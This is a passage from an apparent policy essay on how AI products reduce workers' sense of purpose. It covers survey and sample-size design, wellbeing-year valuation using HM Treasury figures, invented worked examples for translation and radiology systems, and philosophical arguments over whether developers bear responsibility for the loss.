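This comparison works only if purpose would have changed by the same amount in both groups had the product not been released. Surveying both groups at least twice before the release would show whether their levels of purpose were already diverging. Choosing occupations with similar pay and education would also help, since a housing crisis, for example, might affect cleaners more than accountants.

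The researchers must keep following people who leave their jobs, because those people may have lost the most, so they should contact participants at home instead of through their employers. Everyone would answer the questions about life as a whole and about Jahoda's latent benefits, but only those in work would answer the Work and Meaning Inventory. People who feel that nothing they do matters may be less likely to fill in a questionnaire, so the researchers would need to try hard to reach those who stop replying.

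A staggered rollout would give stronger evidence. If a hospital group planned to introduce a translation system at all its sites within a year, it could draw lots to decide which half got it in January and which in December. Any difference in staff's sense of purpose between the two halves in November would then be due to the system or to chance. Kasy and Lehner used a similar lottery to decide who would get a guaranteed job first in Marienthal.

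But the translators who were still waiting would know the system was coming. If that knowledge already made their work less meaningful, the difference between the two halves would be too small, and could even be zero. The rollout would measure only the additional effect of having the system at work. Researchers would still need the comparison with less exposed occupations and a baseline from before the announcement to measure the effect of knowing that the system exists.

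### How many people the survey would need

An average fall of 0.1 standard deviations is small. On the Meaning in Life Questionnaire, where scores for presence of meaning run from 5 to 35 with a standard deviation of about 6, it is about 0.6 points. It could still matter if it affected millions of people.

For a simple comparison of two equal groups, the usual calculation accepts a 5% risk of finding an effect that isn't there and an 80% chance of detecting a real one. The figures 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to those two choices:

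people per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ 0.1² ≈ 1,570

The baseline survey reduces this number, because researchers can allow for how much meaning each person had at the start. If people's scores a year apart correlate at 0.5, somewhat less than the 0.70 that Steger, Frazier and colleagues found after a month, each group needs:

1,570 × (1 − 0.5²) ≈ 1,180

Randomly assigning whole hospitals increases the required sample size again, since colleagues share managers and working conditions and so tend to give similar answers. Suppose 20 people at each hospital complete both surveys, and differences between hospitals account for 2% of the variation in scores. The researchers would have to multiply the sample size by 1 + (20 − 1) × 0.02, or 1.38, which gives about 1,630 people per group. If 30% of participants drop out, they would need to recruit around 2,330 per group, or 4,660 in total, at more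 than 160 hospitals.

Few employers have that many workers in one occupation, so most would have to pool results with other employers. If a company surveyed 100 people before and after introducing AI and found no significant change, it would have learned very little.

Even the large survey could miss serious harm to a minority. If one exposed worker in ten lost half a standard deviation of purpose and the rest were unaffected, the average would fall by only 0.05 standard deviations, and detecting so small a change would take four times as many people. The researchers should also report how many people's scores fell sharply in each group. Some scores will fall sharply by chance or because of events such as a divorce, so only the difference between the groups could be due to AI.

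## Estimating the loss caused by one AI product

A developer has to decide whether to release a product before any survey can show what it did to people. It can still make a rough estimate of the harm from four quantities:

loss = people affected × loss per person × duration × counterfactual share

Each group needs its own estimate, because a product has different effects on people who lose their jobs, people who keep them and people who use the product. The developer can estimate benefits with the same multiplication, and can compare them with the losses if it measures both in the same unit.

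### Wellbeing-years and their price

One such unit is the wellbeing-year, or WELLBY. It equals one point of life satisfaction, on a 0 to 10 scale, for one person for one year. Someone whose rating drops by two points for six months loses one wellbeing-year. Ten people whose ratings each drop by 0.1 for a year together lose the same amount.

The British government uses wellbeing-years to compare public projects. HM Treasury's *Wellbeing Guidance for Appraisal* (2021) values one at £13,000 in 2019 prices, with a range of £10,000 to £16,000. The £13,000 figure is the midpoint between the results of two calculations.

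The lower one starts from the £70,158 that the government attaches to a year of life in full health. People without health problems rate their lives at about 8 out of 10, and the Treasury assumes that a life rated 1 is about as bad as being dead. A healthy year is then worth 7 points:

£70,158 ÷ (8 − 1) ≈ £10,000

The higher one uses the relationship between income and life satisfaction. In research by Daniel Fujiwara, life satisfaction rose by 1.96 points for each increase of 1 in the natural logarithm of income, which means income growing about 2.7 times. For someone on average earnings of £30,673, the price of a point works out at:

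£30,673 ÷ 1.96 ≈ £16,000

These values are still in force. HM Treasury's *The Green Book 2026* (2026), the manual for judging public spending, refers officials to the supplementary guidance for the price of a wellbeing-year. According to Hansard's *Green Book Wellbeing Guidance* (2026), an MP asked the Chancellor in June whether she planned to update that guidance, and she announced no revision. Officials must adjust the price for inflation and economic growth. If prices had risen by 30% since 2019 and real output per person by 2%, for example, a wellbeing-year would now be worth about £17,300.

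The price is open to several objections. One small British study found that people become indifferent between living and dying at a rating of about 2, not 1, which would raise the lower figure to £11,700. The method also assumes that moving from 3 to 4 is worth as much as moving from 7 to 8, that a point means the same to everyone, and that a point lost matters no more than a point gained.

The price also depends heavily on how much money improves people's lives. In the Swedish lottery study, $100,000 raised life satisfaction by about 0.07 points. If that effect lasted 20 years, it would add up to 1.4 wellbeing-years at about $71,000 each, several times the Treasury's figure. But HM Treasury cites a study in which a one-off income loss of about £9,000 reduced life satisfaction by a whole point for a year, which supports the lower end of its range. The £13,000 is therefore best read as what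 people on average would pay for a point, and paying that amount to someone who has lost a point would not necessarily restore it.

### A worked example

Suppose a company is about to release a system that drafts and checks routine business documents. All the inputs are invented, and the counterfactual share is 1 for now, meaning none of the loss would happen without the release.

| Group | People | Change in life satisfaction | Duration | Wellbeing-years |
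|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workers who lose their jobs | 10,000 | −0.5 | 9 months | −3,750 |
| Workers who keep their jobs | 200,000 | −0.05 | 1 year | −10,000 |
| Users | 2,000,000 | +0.01 | 1 year | +20,000 |
| Total | | | | +6,250 |

At £13,000 each, the total is worth about £81 million. If users gain only 0.005 points each, their line falls to 10,000 and the total becomes −3,750, a loss of about £49 million. Using a different price from the Treasury's range would change the size of either result, but it wouldn't turn a loss into a gain. The product breaks even when users gain about 0.007 points each.

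The half-point loss for displaced workers is close to published estimates. What Works Wellbeing's *Unemployment, (Re)employment and Wellbeing*, a review of 99 studies, reports that unemployed people rate their lives about 0.5 points lower than people in work. HM Treasury gives a British estimate of 0.46, with a 95% range from 0.38 to 0.53. Using 0.46 reduces the displaced workers' loss from 3,750 to 3,450 wellbeing-years and raises the total from 6,250 to 6,550. Across the 95% range, the total stays between about 6,000 and 7,200.

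How long people are out of work matters more. If the 10,000 workers needed three years to find new jobs instead of nine months, they would lose 15,000 wellbeing-years and the total would be −5,000. For public projects, HM Treasury tells officials to assume that anyone who takes a newly created job leaves another one, so total employment stays the same. Applied in reverse, this would mean that displaced workers soon find work elsewhere. That assumption gives a reasonable low estimate of the loss from one product in a healthy job market, but the estimate could be too low if other products are replacing the same kind of worker at the same time.

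### The largest terms are the least studied

Unemployment, whose effect on life satisfaction researchers have studied for decades, accounts for only 27% of the loss in the example. The other 73% comes from workers who keep their jobs, and the 0.05 points each of them loses is a guess. In Germany, a rise of one percentage point in unemployment goes with a fall of 0.04 points in life satisfaction among people still in work. The example's product displaces 4.8% of the 210,000 workers in the occupation. If the German figure applied to a single occupation, each worker who stayed would lose 0.19 points, for a total of about 38,000 wellbeing-years. The German figure describes unemployment in general, so it may well not apply here, but it shows how wrong the 0.05 could be.

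The users' gain is even harder to check. If life satisfaction has a standard deviation of 2 points, a simple comparison would need about 250 people per group to detect a difference of 0.5 points, 25,000 to detect 0.05 and 630,000 to detect 0.01. Britain's main official source of wellbeing data is a survey of about 300,000 people a year. HM Treasury is less confident in life satisfaction estimates for small changes of this kind, such as a few more trips to the cinema.

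The average user may not even gain. O'Neill and colleagues cite a systematic review in which about half of the studies were positive about AI's effect on wellbeing and half were negative. The studies were most positive about income, health and cognitive abilities, and most negative about inequality, social relationships and employment.

An average gain of 0.01 could also mean that 20,000 people gain a whole point and everyone else gains nothing. The 20,000 might be people with dyslexia who can now run a business without help with the paperwork. A developer could find some of these people and measure how much their lives had improved. If it can't identify anyone who would notice the difference, it has little reason to believe the estimate of 20,000 wellbeing-years.

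### Small gains for many people and large losses for a few

Each displaced worker in the example loses 0.375 wellbeing-years and each user gains 0.01, so the gains of 38 users offset the loss of one job. Many people would find that unfair. The displaced workers have a serious complaint, whereas hardly any user would notice if the product had never existed. But a rule that no number of small gains can justify a large loss would forbid most labour-saving inventions, including some that almost everyone is now glad of.

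One compromise is to give the larger losses more weight. If a wellbeing-year lost by a displaced worker counted about 2.7 times as much as one gained by a user, the example's total would fall to zero. HM Treasury similarly counts an additional pound as 2.4 pounds when it goes to someone in the poorest fifth of the population. It values everyone's wellbeing-years equally, but asks officials to find out who would be worst affected. A developer who reports only the total of +6,250 hides from decision-makers the choice of how to weight gains and losses.

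### The counterfactual share

If there is a 60% chance that a rival would have released an equivalent product at about the same time, the counterfactual share is 0.4, and it applies to every line. The total shrinks from +6,250 to +2,500, or from −3,750 to −1,500 if users gain half as much. The adjustment doesn't change whether the release does more good than harm.

If the rival would have replaced the same workers, it would also have served the same users, so the share applies to the gains as well as the harm. A developer could easily apply it only to the harm, on the grounds that the jobs were going to disappear anyway. In the version with smaller gains for users, this would shrink the losses from 13,750 to 5,500 while leaving the gains at 10,000, which would turn a net loss of 3,750 into a net gain of 4,500.

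The share can legitimately differ between lines if the rival's product would have been different. Suppose the rival was building a tool that helps office workers write documents but leaves them in charge. Most users would have benefited anyway, while most of the job losses would not have happened. With a share of 0.4 for the gains and 0.8 for the losses, the original example becomes:

20,000 × 0.4 − 13,750 × 0.8 = −3,000

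If the rival is only a few months behind, a share of the loss is too crude an estimate, because a worker who loses her job six months sooner may be out of work for just as long as if she had lost it later. The developer should instead compare what would happen to the worker with and without its product, including how much better or worse off she would be in her next job. This comparison doesn't settle whether a rival's plans morally excuse the developer.

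### Counting income once and purpose at all

The estimate of 0.46 points comes from an analysis that holds income constant, so it measures the effect of unemployment apart from lost income. A developer can therefore add the lost income separately. HM Treasury adds gains in income and wellbeing in the same way for an imaginary programme that helps unemployed young people into work. Each person who gets a job gains £10,456 a year in income, after subtracting lost benefits, plus 0.46 wellbeing-years worth £5,980.

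Adding lost wages to an estimate that does not hold income constant would count the lost income twice. Unemployed Germans rate their lives about 1.3 points lower than employed ones, partly because they have less money. If the developer does count wages, it also has to count what employers save by not paying them. Someone like Denise, who keeps her full salary, has no lost income to add, so an estimate that holds income constant is the right starting point.

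Health effects can also be counted twice. People in poor health tend to be less satisfied with their lives, so HM Treasury warns against adding a separate estimate of lost healthy years to an estimate of lost life satisfaction that already reflects poor health.

Loss of purpose is more likely to go uncounted than to be counted twice. If a worker loses her sense of purpose while her life satisfaction stays the same, her loss enters the estimate as zero. National figures suggest the two can change separately. ONS's *Beyond GDP insights, UK measures of National Well-being* (2026) reports that fewer people in Britain had low life satisfaction than in late 2020, while ratings of how worthwhile people find what they do stayed stable. Part of the improvement in life satisfaction was recovery from the pandemic.

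HM Treasury has no standard monetary value for answers to the "worthwhile" question. Adding a line for purpose in wellbeing-years would count some of the loss twice, because losing purpose lowers some people's life satisfaction, which the total already includes. It is better to report the expected change in purpose next to the total, in its own units.

### Why exposure scores do not predict displacement

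AI exposure scores for occupations, which a developer might use to estimate how many people will lose their jobs, measure only whether AI could do the tasks. Researchers also disagree on how to calculate them. *Who Counts as Exposed?* (2026) cites a systematic review in which different methods often led to contradictory conclusions. *Jobs' AI Exposure Should Be Measured from Evidence, Not Model Priors* (2026) argues that policymakers should not accept scores that come only from asking a language model without giving it any evidence.

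Exposure scores are a weak guide even to who uses AI. *Partial Identification with Multiple Nonlinear Measurements of a Latent Regressor* (2026) combined several of these scores into one and found a correlation of only 0.28 with the share of workers in each of 333 occupations who said in 2024 that they used AI. It also found that highly exposed occupations had gained jobs in 2020 and 2021, when professional work moved online, so a later fall in employment in those occupations could be partly a return to normal.

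Employers also decide what to do with the time AI saves. In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, Gans considers a lawyer whose job is 90% automated. The remaining 10% might expand to fill her day, or her firm might need fewer lawyers. The outcome depends on whether lower prices attract enough new clients, how much skill the remaining tasks require and how the firm divides them. Wages and employment can move in opposite directions. If software takes over an accounting clerk's routine bookkeeping, the remaining work may be harder, so the firm may employ fewer clerks and pay them more.

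Exposure scores that researchers update as AI improves may do better. *AI Exposure Scores* (2026) describes one by Dominski and Lee. Between the winters of 2022–23 and 2024–25, employment fell, unemployment rose and hours shortened in occupations with high scores. This still doesn't show how many jobs any one product removed.

#### What had happened by mid-2026

The most detailed evidence comes from the payroll records of millions of American workers up to June 2026. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen's *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2026) found no sign of widespread job losses. But employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in occupations exposed to AI was 19% lower than it would have been if it had kept pace with employment among young people in less exposed occupations. Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

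The gap arose mainly because employers hired fewer young people, not because more of them lost or left their jobs. The declines were concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to replace human work, while employment was flat or rising where they mostly use it to support workers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim that AI caused all of this. The gap is smaller after allowing for education, some of the trends began before generative AI, and the pattern is weaker in national surveys.

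*The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) uses one of those surveys to examine the summer of 2026, when many new graduates were searching for their first job. Unemployment among recent graduates had not risen significantly compared with earlier summers, older graduates or young people without degrees, even counting people who wanted a job but weren't actively looking. Both results could be right if graduates who can't get into exposed occupations are finding other work.

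The evidence from France is similarly mixed. Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues report in *Generative AI* that permanent hiring of young people has fallen more in occupations exposed to AI than in others since the end of 2022. But fewer contracts are also ending, and total employment at firms that use AI intensively does not differ significantly from that at other firms.

A product can harm young workers without displacing anyone, so the example needs another line for people who would otherwise have entered the occupation. If 4,000 of them each spent six more months unemployed, with life satisfaction 0.5 points lower, together they would lose 1,000 wellbeing-years. The true loss could be larger, since young people are among those whom unemployment harms most, according to What Works Wellbeing. This line would leave out people who quickly found other jobs, even if they had given up on the only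 career they wanted.

### What a developer can estimate before release

Before release, a developer can find out how many people work in the occupations concerned and use published estimates of how unemployment affects workers. It can ask customers in a trial whether they plan to cut jobs, stop hiring or take on more work. Their answers are better evidence than an exposure score, although customers may change their minds or prefer not to say. The developer can also judge how close its rivals are to releasing a similar product.

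Only data from after the release can show how many people lost their jobs or never got one, how long they were out of work, and whether satisfaction rose or fell among users and the workers who kept their jobs. According to OECD's *The WELLBY well-being valuation method in the United Kingdom*, the calculation requires life satisfaction scores from both before and after the change.

HM Treasury considers life satisfaction less suitable for valuing a change that has not yet taken place in some form. A developer of translation software can learn from earlier translation software, but a system that can do most office work has no close precedent, so its developer should give a range. In the example, varying only the users' gain produces a range of −3,750 to +6,250. Reporting only the +6,250 would conceal that the product might do more harm than good.

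For some effects, there isn't enough evidence to estimate even a range. One is probably the loss of purpose among people who keep their jobs but know that a machine could do them. The developer can still describe who would be affected, how many people that is, and how serious and lasting the loss might be. It can also work out how large the effect would have to be to change the decision, which HM Treasury calls switching point analysis.

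Suppose a translation system would cost £2 million more to build in a version that leaves 5,000 translators in charge of the final text. At £13,000 per wellbeing-year, the extra cost is worth paying if it saves at least 154 wellbeing-years, or about 0.03 points per translator for one year. That is about a fifteenth of the estimated effect of being unemployed. The developer doesn't know how much wellbeing this version would save, but it can ask translators who have tried both versions whether the difference matters to them that much.

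## Arguments for and against counting the loss as a developer's responsibility

A developer that asks how much purpose translators would lose has already assumed that the loss is a harm and that a company should take it into account. Philosophers, economists and AI executives dispute both assumptions. People who accept them can still disagree about how much the loss should count against benefits such as better medical care. These disagreements are easy to confuse. For example, whether a rival would have released the same product anyway may affect what the developer should do, but not whether a translator has lost anything.

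### Whether people can find meaning elsewhere

The philosopher Danaher (2017), in *Will Life Be Worth Living in a World Without Work?*, is hopeful about life after work. Scripter (2026), in *Is artificial intelligence a threat to meaningful work and living?*, sets out his argument in order to criticise it. Danaher defines work as using a skill for economic reward. He argues that people can achieve excellence, contribute to society, belong to a community and gain status without work in this sense, and that they already do so through hobbies and volunteering. Automation would free up time from their jobs, so they would do more of this.

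The philosophers Anca Gheaus and Lisa Herzog list these same four goods as what people get from work besides money. Their list leaves out a daily routine, which is one of Jahoda's latent benefits and which few hobbies impose. Danaher also thinks that many people would be better off without jobs, because work puts them under a boss and limits their control over their own lives.

In *Self-Esteem and Technological Unemployment*, Cordasco and Véliz (2025) describe what people might do instead of work. One possibility is play, which the philosopher Bernard Suits defined as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". A golfer could carry the ball to the hole, but she wants to get it there with a club. A machine that plays better golf doesn't spoil this, just as helicopters haven't spoiled mountaineering. Cordasco and Véliz accept that a life of nothing but games might feel empty.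 They would combine play with trying to become an excellent friend, relative and citizen, for instance by serving in a citizens' assembly.

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, makes a similar case in *The Adolescence of Technology*. He thinks that human purpose doesn't depend on being the best in the world at something, and that people can find purpose over long periods in stories and projects they love. He says society would have to stop linking self-worth and meaning to economic value, and warns that it might handle this change badly.

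Amodei is right that people don't need to be the best, but his argument is more reassuring about pride than about being needed. Denise never thought she was the world's best translator, though she did think that her patients would have no leaflets without her. A machine can take away that sense of being needed, even from someone who never cared about her ranking.

Susskind doubts that work provides as much meaning as people suppose. In American surveys he cites, almost 70% of workers were not engaged in their jobs, and only half said they got a sense of identity from them. In Britain, almost 40% of people thought their work made no meaningful contribution to the world. If these people are right, many of them have what Graeber called pointless jobs, and they would lose less meaning to automation than Denise would.

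But low engagement doesn't mean people dislike their jobs. Collier, in *After Work, We'll Have Each Other*, cites surveys in which about 85% of Americans were somewhat or completely satisfied with their jobs. She also describes people who were glad to return to ordinary jobs after the pandemic lockdowns, mainly because they liked feeling competent and respected.

Susskind argues that the connection between work and meaning depends on time and place. Ancient Thebes, for example, barred from public office anyone who had been in trade in the previous ten years. He suggests that people may find meaning in whatever they spend most of their time on, which for now is work.

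Collier agrees that people can live meaningfully without work, but thinks they would lose some freedom. Her examples include courtiers at Versailles, rich women in an American city in the 1980s, and Italian Americans in 1950s Boston who had jobs but didn't much care about them. In each group, people's standing depended on family and social ties, and they put a lot of energy into policing one another's behaviour. Boys in the Boston neighbourhood risked bullying if they did too well at school. One of the rich women, who sat on charity boards, said the "illusion of being useful" satisfied her. Collier thinks work lets people earn respect for what they do instead of who they know.

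These examples come from a few unusual communities, and most retirees manage without a job and don't turn to intrigue as the court at Versailles did. But retirees can still draw on the respect they earned at work, which people who never had a career would lack. Collier's concern therefore applies more to a society that has largely stopped working than to a single displaced profession.

AI might also take over some of the activities that are supposed to replace work. Danaher and the philosopher Sven Nyholm describe "achievement gaps", which occur when a machine does the crucial part of a task and people can no longer take credit for the result. If an AI system wrote the letters and drew up the budget for Denise's swimming pool campaign, she might feel as unnecessary there as she did at the hospital. Games are less at risk because players care about playing themselves.

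### Why a new source of meaning may not cancel the loss

Scripter accepts that people could lead meaningful lives without paid work, but argues that this does not remove the loss for people who have built their lives around a job.

One argument is that as long as most adults work, a person without a job is socially out of place, whatever else she does. Scripter cites the sociologist Hartmut Rosa, who thinks the prevailing culture forces people who lose their jobs to see themselves as freeloaders. This fits evidence that unemployed people feel better once they reach an age when nobody expects them to work.

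The other reason is personal history. Philosophers following Bernard Williams call undertakings "ground projects" when they are so closely tied to someone's existence that they give it meaning. People develop these projects over years and can't exchange them at will. Scripter's example is a lorry driver who loves life on the road and loses the job to self-driving lorries. Music may be a good source of meaning, but not for a man of 50 who has never played an instrument and doesn't want to. Scripter calls this the accessibility problem.

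He thinks AI could make it worse in two ways, possibly both at once. A "meaning whack" is the sudden loss of a source of meaning, which leaves little time to adapt. A "meaning wipe" is the loss of a whole kind of source, such as an occupation, which leaves nothing similar to move to.

Scripter also argues that finding something new does not undo the loss. Someone who remarries happily after her husband's death has still lost him. Scripter applies the philosopher Michael Cholbi's account of grief to work. People grieve when they lose something they had built their identity around, and they may do so even if their lives later go well.

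This part of the argument is plausible but weak on its own. Parents grieve when their children leave home, and few people would call that a harm to prevent. A developer has more reason to worry about people who never find a new source of purpose, or who spend years looking for one.

Scripter doesn't estimate how many people would be affected, and some of the evidence is against him. The German study of people who lost their jobs in mass layoffs found no detectable fall in purpose, and Americans who retired when they reached pension age may have gained a greater sense of it. Many people's sense of purpose evidently depends less on their job than the lorry driver's does. Scripter acknowledges that some people adapt easily, and says his argument concerns a period in which work still dominates most people's lives.

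Danaher could therefore be right about people born in 2050 while Scripter is right about Denise. *Artificial intelligence, superefficiency and the end of work* takes a middle position, that a life without paid work loses specific sources of meaning but can still be meaningful enough. A product released this year will mostly affect people who already have careers, so Scripter's argument matters more to the developer's decision. The loss is a real harm to some of those people, even if a future society could manage very well without jobs.

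This conclusion doesn't depend on a particular moral theory. Bankins and Formosa point out that followers of Kant can value meaningful work because it lets people use their reason to help others, virtue ethicists because it is part of a flourishing life, and utilitarians because it improves wellbeing.

### Whether the loss is the developer's to weigh

#### Employers decide who loses their job

The hospital decides whether to keep Denise. It knows what other work she could do, and it could use the software to translate twice as many leaflets instead of letting her go. It also benefits if it stops paying her. The developer may never learn that she exists, and blaming the developer could give the hospital an excuse for a choice it didn't have to make.

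But two parties can share responsibility for the same outcome. The developer can ask its customers what they will do with the software, whereas no single hospital knows what hospitals in general will do. The developer also influences what customers choose through the product's design, price and advertising. Amodei distinguishes customers who want to do the same work with fewer people from those who want to do more work with the same number. He expects the market to produce both, but thinks AI companies may have some room to steer customers towards doing more.

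Some developers want to replace workers. Scripter quotes a founder of Mechanize, who said the company's goal was to "fully automate work". A company with that aim can hardly claim that only its customers are responsible for layoffs.

Developers' ordinary design choices also affect workers. Ranjit and colleagues found that developers reported emphasising politeness, strictness and imagination in their systems, while workers wanted systems that were straightforward, tolerant and practical. These traits can make a job better or worse, though none of them determines whether someone keeps it.

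If Gans is right, the argument about employers also fails for people whose work loses meaning although their employer never buys the machine.

#### A rival would release the product anyway

Amodei thinks stopping AI development, or even slowing it substantially, is unrealistic because if one company doesn't build a powerful system, others soon will, and if all companies in democratic countries stopped, authoritarian countries would carry on. A developer that cancelled a product to protect translators might therefore lose its customers without saving any translators' jobs.

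When competitors would replace the translators anyway, a company has a good reason not to cancel its product. But suppose five companies are about to release equivalent translation systems. Each correctly calculates that the other four would replace the translators without it, so each puts its own share of the harm at zero. The translators lose their work, yet the five assessments together record no harm. The counterfactual share measures how much each company can change by acting alone, but it is a poor measure of what the companies are doing together.

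Even if rivals would supply hospitals with translation software anyway, their software might leave translators a role, so a developer's choice about its own software still matters. Amodei recognizes this kind of choice in other areas. He is encouraged that some companies have said they will accept significant commercial costs to stop their models from helping bioterrorists, although a less careful rival might not. Bioterrorism is a far graver danger than a loss of purpose, so it justifies higher costs. But a developer that can reduce the loss cheaply has little excuse for not doing so, and one that can't afford to act alone could still support a rule that binds its rivals too.

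#### Governments should manage the transition

Only a government can tax the people who gain from automation, insure everyone who loses from it, or offer guaranteed jobs in every town. Voters can also remove a government that does this badly. Amodei suggests several steps for companies and wealthy people, but concludes that a problem this large will ultimately require government intervention.

This argument is convincing about income but less so about meaning, because the policy people most often propose is a basic income, which Jacobs warns might not make up for the non-monetary benefits of work. Governments also have to react to products they didn't design, and a developer may know that a system can do a translator's whole job a year before a ministry finds out.

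A developer also has to assess its product in the world as it is. If a country has a good scheme for displaced workers, the expected harm there is smaller, and the developer can fairly take that into account, but it can't count on a scheme that hasn't become law.

#### Companies have no mandate to judge what makes life meaningful

Many liberals believe that even an elected government should stay neutral between its citizens' ideas of a good life. Susskind thinks AI challenges this principle, because a government that has to choose between replacing people's income and protecting their jobs may have to take a view on whether work is special. An AI company has even less authority to take such a view. Its staff may love their own work, assume everyone else loves theirs, and end up preserving jobs that other people would be glad to leave.

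That is a strong argument against a company deciding which lives are worth living. A company that refused to automate bookkeeping because it thought bookkeepers ought to enjoy their work would be overstepping. But a developer can ask the bookkeepers and count the loss without making that judgment itself. The bookkeepers will probably disagree with one another, as the workers in Jacobs's survey did about what it would take for them to leave their jobs.

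Leaving meaning out of an assessment isn't neutral either. An assessment that counts the hours a product saves, but not what people valued in those hours, treats the work as only a burden, which is how some workers see it but not others.

#### Ordinary competition costs people their callings too

Suppose a woman has run a bookshop for thirty years, and a better one opens across the road and forces her to close within two years. She has lost her livelihood and perhaps her main purpose in life, but the new owner hasn't wronged her, because she had no right to her customers. If every such loss counted as a wrong, it would often be wrong to open a better shop or sell a labour-saving machine.

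This argument is a good reply to anyone who thinks that a developer wrongs every worker its product displaces, or owes each of them compensation. But a harm assessment should include harms even when nobody is to blame for them. Drug companies, for example, record side effects in patients who freely agreed to take the drug, because doctors need to know about them. A developer can likewise record, without admitting wrongdoing, that translators would lose their purpose.

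Competition also usually leaves the occupation intact, so the bookseller could apply for a job across the road. Losing the whole occupation, as translators might, is worse, but earlier machines also ended whole trades. AI is more worrying than those machines only if it ends many occupations in quick succession.

### Meaning that depends on a mistaken belief

In the July version of Gans's theory, meaning counts even if it rests on a worker's mistaken belief that nothing could replace her. It isn't obvious that anyone should protect a sense of purpose that depends on that mistake.

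Cordasco and Véliz think that self-esteem is worth having for its own sake only if it rests on true beliefs. They explain this with the philosopher Robert Nozick's thought experiment about a machine that could give people any experience they wanted. Someone inside it might feel proud of saving a life, but few people would plug themselves in to get that feeling, because they want to have actually saved someone. Similarly, a radiologist might protect her pride by convincing herself that an AI system reads scans less accurately than it does, but she would then have pride without the achievement that justified it.

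Cordasco and Véliz also doubt that keeping such a system off the market would help workers. The radiologist would know that she still had her job only because of a policy to protect her feelings, and might find that humiliating. Her work would begin to resemble one of Graeber's pointless jobs, since a machine could do it and people were doing it so that they would have jobs. She could still enjoy using her skill, as Sherlock Holmes would enjoy a mystery that a computer could solve faster, but she could no longer think that patients depended on it.

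However, most of the loss Gans describes involves no mistake. A lighthouse keeper who believed that ships relied on him was right until someone installed an automatic lamp. Objections to comforting illusions therefore don't apply to him, and his loss deserves the same consideration as any other.

A worker is mistaken only if the machine already exists and she hasn't heard of it. In that case the developer has no good reason to hide it from her, since she might want to retrain or look for another job while she still has one. But her distress is real, and the developer can influence how bad it is. Doctors tell patients about a diagnosis even when it will upset them, but they take care over how they break the news. Before a public launch, a developer could likewise tell translators' associations what the system does and which parts of the work it does badly.

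People can also make the opposite mistake of believing that a machine can replace them when it can't. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would soon make them obsolete. A decade later, the American College of Radiology described staff shortages as the profession's biggest challenge, according to *Closing the AI Hype Gap* (2026). Besides reading scans, radiologists plan treatment, talk to patients and take legal responsibility for their conclusions. A student who gave up on radiology because of the forecast lost a calling unnecessarily and left patients with one fewer radiologist.

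Hinton was making a prediction rather than advertising a product, but a developer that exaggerates what its system can do could have the same effect on thousands of people at once. Such a loss is clearly the developer's responsibility, because it can occur without any employer acting, a better service doesn't make up for it, and an honest demonstration of the system would prevent it.

### How much the loss should weigh

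Even if developers should count the loss, they need a way to compare it with the benefits. They could add up everyone's gains and losses, give priority to the people who are worst off, or require the consent of those affected. These approaches often agree, but they can conflict when a tool improves diagnosis and leaves few people working in a valued profession.

Suppose a country has 3,000 radiologists who read breast scans, and a new AI system finds cancers that they miss. Any radiologist who loses her work keeps her full salary, so the main cost to her is the loss of purpose and standing. The developer can release the system in three ways. All the figures are invented:

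| Release plan | Lives saved a year | Lives saved in the poorest regions | Radiologists who lose their work | Total in wellbeing-years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replace radiologists everywhere | 200 | 60 | 3,000 | 25,000 |
| Start in the poorest regions | 150 | 120 | 2,000 | 19,000 |
| Let radiologists keep the final say | 170 | 50 | 0 | 23,800 |

The last column assumes that each woman saved lives another 20 years. At 7 points a year, the value that the British Treasury's method gives to a year in good health, that is 140 wellbeing-years each. Each radiologist who loses her work loses 1 point a year, about twice the British estimate for unemployment. For the plan that replaces radiologists everywhere, the total is:

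200 × 140 − 3,000 × 1 = 25,000

Fewer women survive if radiologists keep the final say, because they sometimes overrule the system when it is right. This is a realistic risk, and Cordasco and Véliz cite a study in which radiologists did worse with AI's help because it made them more confident in their wrong predictions.

#### Adding up welfare

Adding up the gains and losses favours replacing radiologists everywhere, but only by 1,200 wellbeing-years over letting them keep the final say. That margin would disappear if each displaced radiologist lost 1.4 points instead of 1. A developer that ignored their loss would calculate a margin of 4,200 and might think the choice was easy.

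The usual complaint about this method is that it ignores who suffers the losses. The Philosophers' Magazine article *the wonderful machines* raises the problem of individuals and communities who bear a disproportionate burden so that total wealth and welfare can rise. In this case, 3,000 people would lose their calling for the benefit of others. But those others would otherwise die, and it would be strange to describe saving them as merely increasing total welfare.

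#### Priority for the worst off

Giving priority to the worst off doesn't favour the radiologists either. A woman who dies at 50 because nobody saw her tumour is much worse off than a doctor who has lost her vocation on full pay. It favours starting in the poorest regions, assuming that women there already have the worst health care and the shortest lives. That plan saves twice as many women in those regions as replacing radiologists everywhere, but 50 fewer women overall.

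The answer would change if the system only delivered healthy women's results a day sooner. The displaced radiologists could then easily be the worst-off people involved, and priority would go to them. Adding up everyone's gains and losses might still favour the system if enough women each gained a little.

#### Consent

The radiologists would probably agree only to the plan that leaves them the final say. Some might accept losing their work, since Cordasco and Véliz suggest that a radiologist devoted to reducing suffering could feel obliged to campaign for a machine that did it better. But if each of the 3,000 had a veto, at least one would surely use it.

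But patients are affected too. Leaving radiologists the final say results in 30 more deaths a year than replacing them everywhere. Nobody knows in advance which women would die, so no one can ask them for their consent. If every woman due for a scan also had a veto, some would reject any plan that increased their risk of dying, and no plan would pass. Keeping the present system wouldn't have everyone's consent either.

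In practice, requiring consent therefore tends to favour people who are already organised and have something to lose. The requirement makes more sense as a guide to how a developer should treat the radiologists than as a test of whether the developer may release the system. The radiologists could reasonably insist on early notice, a say in which tasks they keep, and a secure salary, even if they can't reasonably block a system that gives women better scans.

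#### When medical benefits are not enough

Teslo (2026), in *Curing cancer won't redeem AI*, argues that medical progress cannot make up for everything else. She has a background in biology and regards curing disease as a noble mission, but she thinks vague promises of cures are not worth it if most people become permanently unnecessary, because people need agency and purpose as well as health.

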